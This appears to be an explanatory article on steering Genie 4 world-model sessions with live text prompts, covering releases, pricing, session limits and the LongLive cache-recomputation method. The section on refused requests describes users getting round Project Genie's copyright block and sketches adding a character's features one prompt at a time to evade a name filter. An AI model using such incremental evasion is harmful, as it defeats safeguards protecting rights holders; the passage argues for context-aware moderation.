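# Steering a Genie 4 world with live text prompts, and the part Gemini plays

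## What Genie 4 is and how people use it

Genie 4 is an AI model that generates a place a person can move through. The user describes a scene in words or supplies an image, and the model continuously produces pictures and sound of that scene while the user moves around in it with a keyboard and mouse. The user can also type an instruction at any point, such as adding rain or a second character, and the scene changes without restarting. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the model on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Models from Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, interpret the typed instructions and plan what should follow from them.

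DeepMind has not published the full design. The outline comes from the company's own pages, and several of the finer technical figures come from press reports of Google's developer documentation.

### World models, video generators and game engines

A world model predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts how space, time, gravity and other physical forces will play out in a scene.

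The words "in response to actions" are an important part of the definition. DeepMind tested Genie 3, the previous version, by placing SIMA, an AI agent that carries out tasks in virtual environments, in its worlds. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the simulation had no information about the agent's goals and responded only to what the agent did. Similarly, the model receives a human user's key presses and typed text but not their unspoken plans.

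An example helps to distinguish a world model from two more familiar technologies that also put moving scenes on a screen. *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind's product page for the model, includes a sample scene of a watermelon resting on a stone plinth in a sunlit courtyard. Suppose the melon rolls off.

An ordinary video generator produces a fixed clip. If the clip shows the melon falling, it falls the same way in every viewing, and the viewer can't change what happens.

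A game engine, the software that runs most video games, works from explicit objects and rules. It stores the melon's position, shape and weight in memory. Physics code calculates how the melon falls, and a separate part of the program draws the result. The engine keeps this data even when the player turns away.

A world model like Genie 4 has no such entry. It predicts the next picture from the pictures so far and the user's input, and it produces a falling melon from patterns it learned in training. Nobody had to model the fruit or write a rule for how it bursts, so users can ask for things no programmer prepared. But no rule guarantees that the melon will still be there, or still be one melon, when the user looks back. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) called Genie 2 "effectively a game engine driven entirely by generative AI", which is a fair description of what such a model is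 for, though its internal workings have little in common with a game engine's.

### Frame-by-frame generation

Genie 4 makes its pictures in sequence, and each new one depends on the earlier pictures and on what the user is doing at that moment. This is frame-by-frame generation; researchers also call it autoregressive generation. Reduced to its outline, the loop is short:

1. The opening text or image fixes how the scene looks at the start.
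2. The model takes the earlier frames, the current key presses and any text the user has typed, and predicts the next frame.
3. The screen shows that frame, which now counts as one of the earlier frames.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the session ends.

Genie 4 runs at 24 frames per second, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the release to developers. That leaves about 42 milliseconds per frame on average, and one minute of exploration takes 1,440 frames.

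The loop makes live instructions possible. Twenty seconds into a session, the model has not yet generated the twenty-first second, so a new instruction can still affect it. Google's *Project Genie*, the launch post for the web app in which subscribers explore Genie worlds, draws a related contrast between static 3D snapshots, which are complete before the user enters, and Genie 3, which generates the path ahead as the user moves.

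It also has a well-known weakness. In late 2024 the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft that generated each frame from the previous one. Willison noticed that whenever he looked straight up at the sky or straight down at the ground, he got a new world afterwards. This is probably because a picture of blank sky contains no information for rebuilding the valley below it.

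DeepMind's later models retain more of the past. The Decoder reproduces Genie 3 frames from the start of a session, 20 seconds in and 40 seconds in. The trees beside an ancient gate are still in place in all three, although the camera has moved. 凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 uses a rolling window of frames and has no lasting 3D objects. A rolling window normally drops its oldest contents as new ones arrive. DeepMind lists drift, meaning gradual, unrequested changes to details or objects, among Genie 4's limitations.

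### One session, from start to end

The user controls a session through three kinds of input: a world description, navigation input and live prompts.

A user starts with a world description, which is the text or image that sets the scene. One short sample on DeepMind's product page describes only a show at the Royal Opera House that has just finished and a character who is a member of the audience. Other samples run to hundreds of words and specify the lens, the light, the sounds and a list of things to leave out. A prompt for a stained-glass landscape excludes real grass and real water, and one for a river scene specifies exactly two axolotls. Several samples have separate parts for "Environment" and "Character", and the character can be a person or an object such as an empty rowboat. Users who supply an image can ask the model in the text to treat it as the exact first frame.

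Google DeepMind warns that legible lettering often appears only if it is in the world description, so a user who wants a readable shop sign is better off including its wording there than counting on adding it later. For people who would rather not write a long description, Project Genie now includes an agent that builds a custom world with the user through conversation, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

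Once the scene is running, the user explores it with navigation input, meaning keyboard and mouse commands that move the user or the camera. These commands don't specify what the world should contain.

A live prompt is text that the user types while the world is running to change what happens next. DeepMind recommends keeping these prompts simple and says that they can shape events, camera angles and sound. The user can therefore control the camera with either keys or live prompts.

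虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business and technology outlet, describes a test video posted on X that combines text prompts with keyboard controls. It shows a Victorian tea table with steaming coffee, cakes and a mouse in a suit. The operator types that a porcupine walks past, then that the mouse grows wings, then that it flies. The mouse grows wings, takes off and lands on a coffee cup. A row of porcupines walks slowly past behind the cup, although the prompt, as 虎嗅网 quotes it, asked for one. Between prompts, the operator can steer the mouse with the W, A, S and D keys and switch between first-person and third-person views. Because this is a single clip that a user chose to post, it doesn't show how often a session goes well.

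Genie 4 also responds faster to keys than to text. On a fast connection, the picture responds to the keyboard in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and to a typed change in about one to two seconds, according to 凤凰网, which cites Unite.AI's report on Google's implementation guide. The controls stutter noticeably if a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to travel to the server and back. This is more likely for users far from the United States, because for now Google runs the developer service only from American data centres.

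Users cannot resume or re-enter a world after the session ends, 凤凰网 reports. For developers, closing the web page or losing the connection does not immediately stop generation or billing. The developer's program has to send a command to complete or cancel the session.

### Earlier versions and the release of Genie 4

The first Genie, from early 2024, learned the rules of interactive environments purely from video, without labels for the actions in it, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 on 4 December that year, hoping to train and test AI agents in a limitless supply of new worlds. Genie 2 produced pictures at 360p and could in theory run for up to 60 seconds, but in practice it often went wrong much earlier (Engadget, *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*). In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025)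 announced a model that users could navigate in real time at 720p and that stayed consistent for a few minutes. Genie 3 also introduced what DeepMind calls "promptable world events", the forerunners of Genie 4's live prompts. These are changes to a running world that the user requests in text. The abstract of DeepMind's NeurIPS talk, *Genie 3*, describes them as a way to alter the world on the fly.

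DeepMind released Genie 4 in stages, starting on 27 October 2026 with a research preview for trusted testers only. 虎嗅网 wrote the next day that subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, were already getting it in batches, but Gangwar's account contradicts this, and DeepMind's product page confirms that trusted testers came first. On 18 November, DeepMind opened it to eligible Ultra subscribers through Project Genie, and subscribers to the Google AI Pro plan could join a waiting list (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). A day later, Google added the model to the Gemini API, which let developers build it into their own software (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

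### Picture, sound and price

According to the developer post, Genie 4 produces 720p video, the same resolution as Genie 3, and generates its own audio, unlike Genie 3, which was silent. The sound includes background noise, music and speech. In an interview cited by 虎嗅网, DeepMind research engineer Hang Qi said that one model predicts sound and picture jointly. All output carries SynthID, Google's imperceptible watermark for AI-generated material. 凤凰网 adds that the sound is in stereo and that developers can get only landscape 16:9 video and can't choose the frame rate.

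The available prices, too, come from 凤凰网's report of Google's official list. Google charges by the token, the small unit AI companies use to measure a model's input and output. Video with sound costs $17.50 per million tokens, and each frame counts as 240 tokens. One second uses 5,760 tokens and costs about ten cents, and a minute costs about $6.05. Text input costs $1.50 per million tokens, so even a world description of several hundred words adds well under a cent. There is no free tier. The three paid tiers allow 2, 5 or 10 sessions at once and 50, 250 or 1,000 requests a day.

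### How long a session lasts

Published figures for duration differ. In coverage of the announcement, Gangwar wrote that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, and 虎嗅网 repeated that figure from The Verge. A version of DeepMind's product page that already mentions the November release gives about one minute. 凤凰网 reports two more figures from the developer documentation.

| Source | Figure | What the figure describes |
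|---|---|---|
| Gangwar, 28 October | up to two minutes | how long a scene stays consistent |
| Google DeepMind, product page | around a minute | continuous interaction |
| 凤凰网, 20 November | 120 seconds | the longest single session for developers |
| 凤凰网, 20 November | the first 45 to 90 seconds | the best visual coherence and object permanence |

The figures do not all measure the same thing, as the right-hand column shows, but DeepMind does not explain on its product page how the one-minute figure there relates to the two-minute figure in the coverage.

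Comparisons with Genie 3 don't help either. Gangwar called two minutes double Genie 3's limit, which fits the 60 seconds that Project Genie then allowed per world. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter had claimed in 2025 that Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes. When Genie 4 arrived in Project Genie, Google raised the Genie 3 limit there to three minutes, as overfeed.news reports, so the older model now allows longer visits than any of the figures for Genie 4. The cautious choice for a demonstration is to put whatever matters most in the first 45 seconds, which fall within every figure in the table.

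## What a user can change while the world is running

A live prompt, typed while the world is running, changes only what comes after it. If the user types "it starts to rain" twenty seconds in, the first twenty seconds stay dry.

### What counts as a live prompt

With a live prompt, the user keeps the current world and requests one change, such as rain. The user can also add rain to the world description and start again, but the model then generates the whole place again, so the path may bend the other way and the house beside it may have a different roof. Google's launch post for Project Genie uses the term "remixing" for a version of this, in which the user builds on the prompt of an existing world to make a new one.

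Users can also download videos of their explorations from Project Genie and add rain with an editing program. Because all the frames already exist, users can make it rain from the opening shot or remove the rain again, but they can't walk around in the edited video.

Users can also navigate while the world is running. Holding down the W key moves the user up a valley but doesn't specify what lies ahead. The user can specify that with a text prompt such as "A landslide blocks the path", which works even if they are standing still.

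Camera control is hard to classify because DeepMind's product page lists it under both keyboard and mouse input and text. The simplest way to classify it is by how the user makes the request. Dragging the mouse to tilt the view is navigation input, and typing "look up at the bridge from below" is a live prompt, even if both lead to the same picture. The mouse is quicker and lets the user stop at exactly the right angle. Text can refer to things in the scene, so the user can ask for a view of the bridge without first finding it.

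DeepMind has not published the format in which these inputs reach Genie 4. Runway, which makes AI video tools, has published one for a comparable system. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes camera movement as a separate stream that gives the viewpoint's shift and rotation for every frame. The user sets the general perspective, such as a third-person view that follows one character, in written rules at the start. Project Genie worked similarly when it opened with Genie 3. Users chose first or third person before entering and adjusted the camera as they moved. Runway also lets users bind a recurring text action to a key, so a key press can deliver a text instruction. DeepMind describes no such feature for Genie 4.

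### The kinds of change

According to Gangwar's account of the launch, Google promises that users can change the weather, move the camera and add people or objects while Genie 4 keeps everything consistent. This is hard because users usually type only what should change, but expect everything else to stay as it was.

A change of weather or light affects nearly the whole picture. When it starts to rain, for example, the sky darkens, shadows soften or vanish, and surfaces look wet. The model therefore has to redraw almost everything while keeping every tree, wall and person where it was.

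When the user changes the camera angle, the whole image changes, but the objects in the world must keep their number, shape and relative positions. This is difficult for surfaces the camera has not yet shown. For example, the model must generate the back of a house to fit its front.

A new person or animal takes up only part of the picture. It has to fit the scene's scale and lighting, keep the same clothes or markings, and leave the existing characters unchanged. It also has to keep acting without a new prompt for every step. DeepMind lists complex interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment as an open research problem, so a scene probably gets harder to simulate with each character the user adds.

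New objects are easier in this respect. A suitcase on a platform, for example, has no behaviour of its own, but it needs something to rest on and should still be there when the user looks back.

An event is something that happens, such as a door opening or the watermelon rolling off its plinth. The things involved must change in a sensible order, and bystanders and scenery should change only if the event reaches them.

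Sound can change with the picture or without it. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 adds background noise automatically. In the November announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), Google describes audio that "adapts as the scene unfolds", from background sound to characters' dialogue. Adding rain should therefore also add the sound of rain. Asking only for quieter music should not affect the picture. DeepMind says real-time audio still needs to be more accurate.

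These changes differ in how much of the scene they affect and in how long a user would expect them to last:

| Change | Part of the scene affected | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or light | the whole scene | lasting, until the weather changes again |
| Camera angle | the whole view, but nothing in the world | until the user moves the camera |
| New person or animal | one part | lasting, until it leaves |
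| New object | one part | lasting |
| Event | usually one part; a flood affects everything | momentary, often with a lasting result |
| Sound | one source or the whole background | a shout is momentary, background music lasts |

Events fit this list least neatly, because an event can end within seconds while its result remains. In one of Runway's demonstrations, a prompt makes a desert sunset fade into a starry night, which should last after the fade ends.

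Runway's format explicitly separates the lasting description of a world from a timed list of actions. Each action has a start time and an end time, and is assigned to either one subject or the scene itself. In a published example, a street sweeper sweeps leaves, points ahead and gives a woman directions. Each of these actions is a separate entry that may overlap with others. Speech also counts as an action, with the line written out.

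DeepMind's product page describes no comparable way to set an end time or choose an addressee, so Genie 4 users apparently have to specify both in the wording of the prompt. For example, "a gust of wind" implies a shorter duration than "it becomes windy", and "the man sits down" is ambiguous in a room with two men.

### A worked example: the rowboat

One of DeepMind's demonstration worlds shows how these demands combine. In its description, the viewer is directly above a calm, dark pond framed by lily pads and pink water lilies, in warm, dappled sunlight. An empty wooden rowboat with three bench seats floats in the open water, and the description specifies that it is still. The three live prompts below are illustrative and don't come from DeepMind. The comments describe what a good response would contain, not what Genie 4 produced.

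After the prompt "It starts to rain," the view from above should show rain mostly as rings spreading across the water and dark spots on the planks. The sunlight should probably fade, although the prompt doesn't mention light, so a sunny shower would also satisfy it. The sound of drops on wood and water should begin. The boat and lily pads must stay where they are, and the boat must keep its three seats. The rain should continue through the next two prompts because it is a lasting change.

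The prompt "The camera drops to water level" changes the picture completely, though nothing in the pond should change. The round lily pads look like thin strips, the side of the boat hides most of the seats, and the rain falls past the viewer. The model has to make up the far bank, the sky and the outside of the hull, which were not in the original view. The prompt also conflicts with the world description, which asks for a "direct top-down aerial view". DeepMind doesn't explain on its product page how Genie 4 resolves such conflicts, though most users would expect it to follow the newer instruction. Navigation keys might not be a substitute for the prompt, since the description lists the rowboat under "Character" and the keys may well move the boat.

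The prompt *"A heron lands on the boat"* introduces both a new animal and an event. The bird has to fly in from somewhere, slow down and fold its wings. The landing takes a second or two, but the heron should then stay, without duplicating or changing size or colouring, until it flies off or the user asks for something else. The boat should dip a little under its weight. The rain, the low camera and the lilies should remain.

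The order of the prompts matters. If the heron landed before the camera moved, the model would first show the bird from above and then have to produce a matching side view. The number of prompts also matters. DeepMind warns that drift becomes more noticeable after multiple complex edits, so the three seats are more likely to have changed by the third prompt than by the first.

### What is new since Genie 3

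Genie 3's promptable world events already allowed this kind of change in August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave weather, new objects and new characters as examples, and described the events as a more expressive form of interaction than navigation alone. They also had research in mind, since an AI agent learning in a generated world could use "what if" situations to practise handling the unexpected.

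In their web demonstration, Parker-Holder and Fruchter let visitors choose a setting and then an event. This showed several such changes working, but it couldn't show how well Genie 3 handled prompts that visitors wrote themselves. They also pointed out that the agent in the world does not necessarily perform these events itself. For instance, a prompt could start a storm around the agent, while the agent's own actions remained limited.

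When Project Genie opened in January 2026, Google's launch post listed promptable events among the Genie 3 capabilities not yet in the app. Promptable events arrived with the November update, which also brought Genie 4 to the app. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) lists "real-time events" among Genie 3's additions but doesn't explain how users enter them.

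Prompting mid-session was new for Project Genie's subscribers when Genie 4 launched, but DeepMind had demonstrated the underlying idea more than a year before. That makes some of the publicity easy to misread. Google wrote in its Genie 4 announcement, as quoted by らぼまる, "You can now prompt mid-session to change the world you created." TechCrunch's launch report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), also highlighted typing prompts mid-simulation as a feature of the new model.

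The clearest addition in Genie 4 is sound. Genie 3 was silent, so prompts could not produce cheering or speech. Gemini's planning of events with several steps is also part of the Genie 4 launch. DeepMind now says users can direct the camera in words, too. Parker-Holder and Fruchter did not include this in their examples for Genie 3, though the older model may have been able to do it. DeepMind calls Genie 4 its most realistic and interactive world model yet, but its product page contains no measurements of how much more reliably the model follows live prompts.

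### Prompting advice and shortened demonstrations

DeepMind recommends a single opening description or image, followed by simple live prompts. In the sample worlds, the opening description specifies whatever must stay constant: the visual style, the perspective, the number of animals, and the things that must never appear. "Exactly two axolotls" belongs there because a third may appear before a user can type it as a live prompt.

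Several descriptions also set up an event without mentioning it. In one, a magician stands beside an open box with a live peacock in it. In another, the user holds a wizard's wand in a room full of fragile porcelain animals, and the description keeps every animal frozen. DeepMind presents both under the heading "Direct complex events", so the events presumably come from live prompts.

The opening text can also describe continuous movement. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a Genie researcher suggests starting with an image and some text, such as a photo of a dog on a beach with text explaining that the sea is choppy. A user who wants the sea to be rough from the start doesn't need a live prompt for it.

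DeepMind warns of drift after complex edits, which fits the advice to keep live prompts simple. In the rowboat example, the user would send the rain, the camera move and the heron as separate prompts. This also makes a failure easier to spot and correct.

DeepMind's own demonstrations are weaker evidence of what a user will experience. According to the disclaimer on the product page, all the recordings show real-time interactions with Genie 4, steered by keyboard, mouse and text, but the results are for illustrative purposes and DeepMind shortened the sequences. The clips can therefore show that a change is possible, but not how long it took to appear, what the scene looked like in the parts DeepMind cut, or how many attempts came before the one shown.

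### Refused requests and watermarks

DeepMind gives few details about what Genie 4 refuses. Its product page mentions "strict safety guardrails" in line with the policies for its other models, and internal evaluations, conducted before the preview, that aimed to prevent harmful or malicious content. The page does not list forbidden subjects.

The best-documented refusals date from the launch of Project Genie in January 2026, when the app still ran on Genie 3. Jay Peters, a reporter for The Verge, generated playable imitations of Nintendo games, including one in which a character resembling Link from *The Legend of Zelda* surprised him by opening a paraglider. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) reports that shortly before Peters published his article, the app stopped generating worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the "interests of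 third-party content providers".

The block was narrow. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* reports that other users posted worlds in the style of Harry Potter and Grand Theft Auto. DeepMind product manager Diego Rivas told The Verge that the company was "monitoring closely and listening". ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reports that copyright holders removed some of the clips, though users could apparently still make more. Kotaku called the imitations illegal, but that is a games site's opinion, not a court ruling.

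The episode is weak evidence about live prompts. Project Genie had no promptable events at the time, so the app only had to screen what users supplied before a world started running.

Once users can type during a session, a check at the start is no longer enough. A user may begin with a quiet school playground and then add something harmful. A prompt can also be harmless on its own but objectionable in context, such as "he falls off" when the man is on a roof rather than a sofa. Someone who knows that the app rejects a famous character's name could start with a plumber in plain clothes and add the red cap, the moustache and the overalls one at a time. The check therefore has to consider each new prompt together with the scene and the earlier prompts, and finish within a second or two for the world to keep responding at its usual speed.

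There is reason to check the generated frames as well as the text, because the frames can contain things that nobody typed. Peters's paraglider, for example, probably appeared because the model had learned from videos of the game, in which players often jump and then glide.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged in 2025 that Genie 3's open-ended, real-time capabilities created new challenges for safety, but they did not describe a method for screening prompts. Neither the Genie 4 product page nor the Project Genie launch post describes a check on text entered mid-session. Google may well have one, particularly as Gemini models interpret the prompts and could refuse some. Google has not explained in these documents whether a check runs on every prompt, whether it takes the current picture into account, or what happens to the running world when a prompt fails it.

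Everything that users generate in Project Genie carries Google's SynthID watermark in both the picture and the sound, according to overfeed.news. *To musíte vyzkoušet* (Kárník, 2026) reports that output from the Gemini API carries the watermark too. Marking the picture and the sound separately is useful because people can mute a clip or reuse only its soundtrack. The watermark does not prevent a harmful scene from appearing.

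## How a running generator can take in new text

DeepMind has not disclosed how Genie 4 feeds new text into its neural network, but other researchers have published how their generators accept new prompts while running. The most useful example is LongLive, a video generator from researchers at NVIDIA, MIT and three universities in Hong Kong and mainland China. Their paper, *LongLive* (2025), covers its design, training and tests.

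Like Genie 4, LongLive generates video frame by frame using diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. 虎嗅网 reports that the Genie team describes its system as a language model working with a diffusion generator. But LongLive has no keyboard control or sound. It can show that a method works, though DeepMind may have chosen a different one.

### The generator as a probability

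A generator of this kind draws each new frame from a probability distribution:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ, cₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". The symbols stand for the following:

- xₜ is frame number t, which the model is about to produce. In Genie 4 it would include the matching slice of sound, since one model predicts both.
- x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the frames so far.
- aₜ is the navigation input at that moment, such as a held W key.
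- cₜ is the text in force. At the start this is the world description, and live prompts change it later.

The model draws at random from the likely frames, so the same prompt in the same scene can produce a bird that enters from the left one time and from the right another.

The probability of a whole session of n frames is the product of these steps:

p(x₁ | a₁, c₁) × p(x₂ | x₁, a₂, c₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, aₙ, cₙ)

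Suppose a user's request for rain takes effect after 20 seconds. At 24 frames per second, 480 frames already exist. The first 480 terms of the product contain only the old text, so the new prompt can't alter them. The model draws frame 481 with the new text, but from an entirely dry history. Frame 482 has one frame made with the new text in its history, and frame 529, two seconds after the change, has 48. As rainy frames accumulate, the history also makes further rain increasingly likely.

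Many video generators can't take in new text while running because they generate all the frames of a clip together. Each frame depends on later frames as well as earlier ones, so no frame is final until the whole clip is finished. They are also slow. According to *LongLive*, SkyReels-V2 needs about 50 minutes on an H100, a data-centre chip, to make 60 seconds of video.

The formula also shows why a change of prompt is awkward. Write h for the history x₁, …, xₜ₋₁. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, then gives:

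p(xₜ | h, aₜ, cₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | h, aₜ) × p(cₜ | xₜ, h, aₜ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(xₜ | h, aₜ) measures how naturally a frame continues the video, and p(cₜ | xₜ, h, aₜ) measures how well the text fits that frame. A slightly darker sky with the first few drops does reasonably well on both, whereas another sunny frame would fit the text badly and a sudden downpour would break the continuity. A good transition has to satisfy both terms, although the network doesn't calculate them separately.

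It is also unclear what cₜ contains after a live prompt. In LongLive, each new prompt replaces the previous one, and the prompts used in training describe the whole scene again. Genie 4 users can type just "it starts to rain". If those words replaced the world description of the rowboat scene, the text would no longer mention a boat, and only the earlier frames would keep it in the picture. The system could add the new words to the old description, or a language model could rewrite the description to include them. Google DeepMind states that Gemini interprets prompts, which is compatible with either method.

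### The time available for each frame

Genie 4 generates 24 frames per second with 48 kHz stereo sound, according to Google's release note for developers, as copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The Decoder reported the same frame rate for Genie 3. Genie 4 has an average of 42 milliseconds per frame to produce a 1280 × 720 picture (921,600 pixels) and 2,000 sound samples for each stereo channel.

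This 42-millisecond budget limits how much work the generator can do per frame, but the generator can take longer to respond to an input. 凤凰网 reports response times that amount to roughly 5 to 12 frames for a key press and 24 to 48 frames for a typed change. Processing a live prompt can therefore take much longer than one frame, as long as new pictures keep arriving in the meantime.

The LongLive researchers measured several open systems on a single H100. Converted into time per frame, their results show how demanding the budget is:

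| System | Frames per second | Time per frame | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1 | 0.19 | 5.3 seconds | 832 × 480 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 0.49 | 2.0 seconds | 960 × 540 |
| Wan2.1 | 0.78 | 1.3 seconds | 832 × 480 |
| Self Forcing | 17.0 | 59 milliseconds | 832 × 480 |
| LongLive | 20.7 | 48 milliseconds | 832 × 480 |

The researchers built LongLive from a model called Wan2.1. Both have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, but LongLive is about 27 times faster. It removes noise in only a few steps, reuses stored results from earlier frames, and uses only a short stretch of the preceding video to generate each new frame.

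Wan2.1's clips play at 16 frames per second, or 62.5 milliseconds per frame. At that rate, LongLive generates video faster than a viewer watches it. But it would be too slow for Genie 4 on the same chip, even if Genie 4's frames didn't have 2.3 times as many pixels. On an NVIDIA 5090, LongLive generated 12.6 frames per second. Storing the model's numbers less precisely raised that to 16.4, with a small loss of quality.

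Some of the speed comes from generating frames in groups, which delays the response to a new prompt. Self Forcing, a 2025 training method that LongLive builds on, reaches 17.0 frames per second when it generates frames in small groups, but only 8.9 when it generates them one at a time. LongLive works in groups of three "latent frames", compressed units that each cover about a quarter of a second. A prompt that arrives just after a group has started probably has to wait for the next one, which adds a delay of up to about 0.7 seconds of video, not counting other processing.

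### Why stored results can hold the old prompt

LongLive is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. It divides each frame into patches and passes them through many layers, which alternate between self-attention and cross-attention. Self-attention layers give the patches of a new frame information from earlier frames, and cross-attention layers give them information from the text.

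In self-attention, every earlier patch supplies a "key" and a "value". The network uses the keys, which are sets of numbers, to find relevant patches, and the values hold the information to pass on. When the model draws the front of a boat, it can match keys from earlier pictures of that boat and use their values to draw the same planks again.

Earlier frames never depend on later ones in this design, so their keys and values stay the same as the video continues. The generator computes them once and stores them in the cached history, which researchers call the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the earlier frames again for every new frame.

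The cached history holds traces of the prompt as well as the frames' appearance. While the model was generating a sunny frame, the cross-attention layers mixed the words of the sunny description into its patches, and the next self-attention layer computed keys and values from that mixture. The trace is strong because this process repeats throughout the network.

In simplified notation, let K(x, c) be the stored result for frame x, computed under text c. The generator then draws each frame from:

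p(xₜ | K(x₁, c₁), …, K(xₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁), aₜ, cₜ)

Here, the old text remains in every stored result after cₜ changes, whereas in the original formula it disappears immediately. When the user asks for rain, the whole cached history still describes sunshine.

### Keep, discard or recompute the cache

The simplest way to handle a new prompt is to keep the cached history and continue with the new text. The video stays smooth, but the generator may follow the new prompt late or not at all. The LongLive paper calls this "prompt inertia".

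A generator can also discard the cache. It then follows the new prompt readily but has no record of the earlier scene, so the picture may jump and the boat may look different.

LongLive instead recomputes the cache from the existing frames under the new prompt, which the researchers call "KV recache". For a change from sun to rain, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The generator produces frames under the sunny description and stores their keys and values.
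2. The new prompt arrives, and the generator stops at the next point where it can switch.
3. It passes the recent frames through the network again, this time together with the text about rain.
4. It replaces the stored keys and values with the new ones.
5. It generates the next frame from the refreshed cache and carries on as before.

The frames don't change. In the notation above, K(x, sun) becomes K(x, rain) for the same picture x. The generator still has a record of where the boat was and how it was moving, but the text mixed into that record now matches the user's request.

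The researchers compared the three approaches on 10-second videos in which the prompt changed after five seconds. They used VBench, a set of automated tests for video generators, to measure visual consistency, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to measure agreement with the new prompt. Higher is better in every column.

| Treatment of the cache | Background consistency | Subject consistency | Match with the text |
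|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 92.75 | 89.59 | 28.95 |
| Keep | 94.77 | 93.69 | 25.92 |
| Recompute | 94.81 | 94.04 | 27.87 |

Recomputing the cache was as consistent as keeping it, and recovered about two thirds of the difference in text match between keeping and discarding it. It did not follow the text quite as well as starting with an empty cache, as expected, because the old frames still show the old scene after the old words are gone. The researchers give no margins of error, so the tiny differences in consistency between "keep" and "recompute" probably mean nothing, but the differences in text match are much larger.

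One example begins with a steaming burger, and the new prompt asks for pepper to be sprinkled onto the patty. Discarding the cache produces the pepper but changes the picture abruptly. Keeping the cache gives a smooth video, but the pepper appears late or not at all. Recomputing the cache adds the pepper and keeps the burger recognisably the same.

### What recomputing costs

*LongLive* reports that recomputing once added about 6% to the time needed to generate a 10-second video. The added time is small because the network only has to process existing pictures again, whereas generating a new picture takes several rounds of removing noise.

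A live system, though, has to do the extra work all at once. At LongLive's speed, a 10-second video takes a little under eight seconds to generate, and 6% of that is nearly half a second. Genie 4 would have to show about 11 frames in that time. Without finished frames in reserve or a second processor for the recomputation, the picture would pause. This delay would fit within the one to two seconds Genie 4 takes to respond to text, but that doesn't show that Genie 4 recomputes anything.

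The amount of computation also depends on how much history there is. LongLive's recent history covers only nine latent frames, or about two seconds. The Decoder reported that Genie 3 takes up to a minute of earlier detail into account, nearly 30 times as much. If Genie 4 has a similarly long memory, recomputing all of it after every live prompt would take much more computation. DeepMind could recompute only the latest part, or use a design in which the text affects the stored history less.

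LongLive makes up for its short memory by permanently keeping the first three latent frames, called a "frame sink". These frames are a fixed reference for how the subject and the scene should look. In tests, using nine recent latent frames plus the three opening ones gave almost the same consistency as a window of 21, while cutting computing time by 28% and peak memory by 17%.

A fixed reference may be less helpful when users want a lasting change. The opening frames would help preserve the rowboat's three seats, but they also show the pond in sunshine, which could make the rain less likely to last. The researchers did not test this case separately.

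Recomputing the cache from a short window may also lose information. The stored results for recent frames can contain traces of much older frames, because the model used the older frames when it generated the recent ones. If it rebuilds the cache from only the last two seconds, some of these traces probably disappear. This would remove the old prompt, but it might also remove a detail of something last in view ten seconds ago.

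### LongLive over a full minute

A single change after five seconds is an easier test than a session in which a user types repeatedly, so the researchers also made 160 one-minute videos, each with six prompts of ten seconds each. One sequence starts with a woman in a white gown among drifting petals and pink smoke. She lifts her hand, a breeze rises, she closes her eyes, a small bird flies in, and it settles on her finger while the smoke thickens.

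For comparison, the researchers adapted SkyReels-V2 and Self Forcing to accept the same sequences. LongLive had the highest overall quality score, 84.38, against 82.46 for Self Forcing and 80.49 for SkyReels-V2. The scores for how well each ten-second part matched its own prompt were less even:

| Part of the video | LongLive | Self Forcing | SkyReels-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | 28.85 | 28.46 | 20.96 |
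| 10–20 seconds | 25.68 | 24.89 | 22.51 |
| 20–30 seconds | 24.64 | 23.53 | 25.78 |
| 30–40 seconds | 24.23 | 22.96 | 18.45 |
| 40–50 seconds | 24.32 | 23.07 | 19.57 |
| 50–60 seconds | 24.32 | 23.19 | 19.61 |

LongLive beat Self Forcing in every part, and SkyReels-V2 in all but one. But its score fell by more than four points in the first half-minute before levelling off. The later prompts may be harder to score, since CLIP can recognise a woman in a white gown more easily than the closing of her eyes. The model may also follow a prompt less closely once it has a history to continue. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

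The tests on ordinary short clips give a similar reason for caution. LongLive had the best total score, but it scored only 76.47 for following the meaning of the text, compared with 80.09 for Wan2.1, the model it was built from, and 81.28 for the version of Self Forcing that works in groups of frames. The researchers conclude that LongLive's short-clip ability has not suffered. The total score supports that, but the text-following scores show that LongLive, which was built for changing prompts, follows a single prompt less well than Wan2.1.

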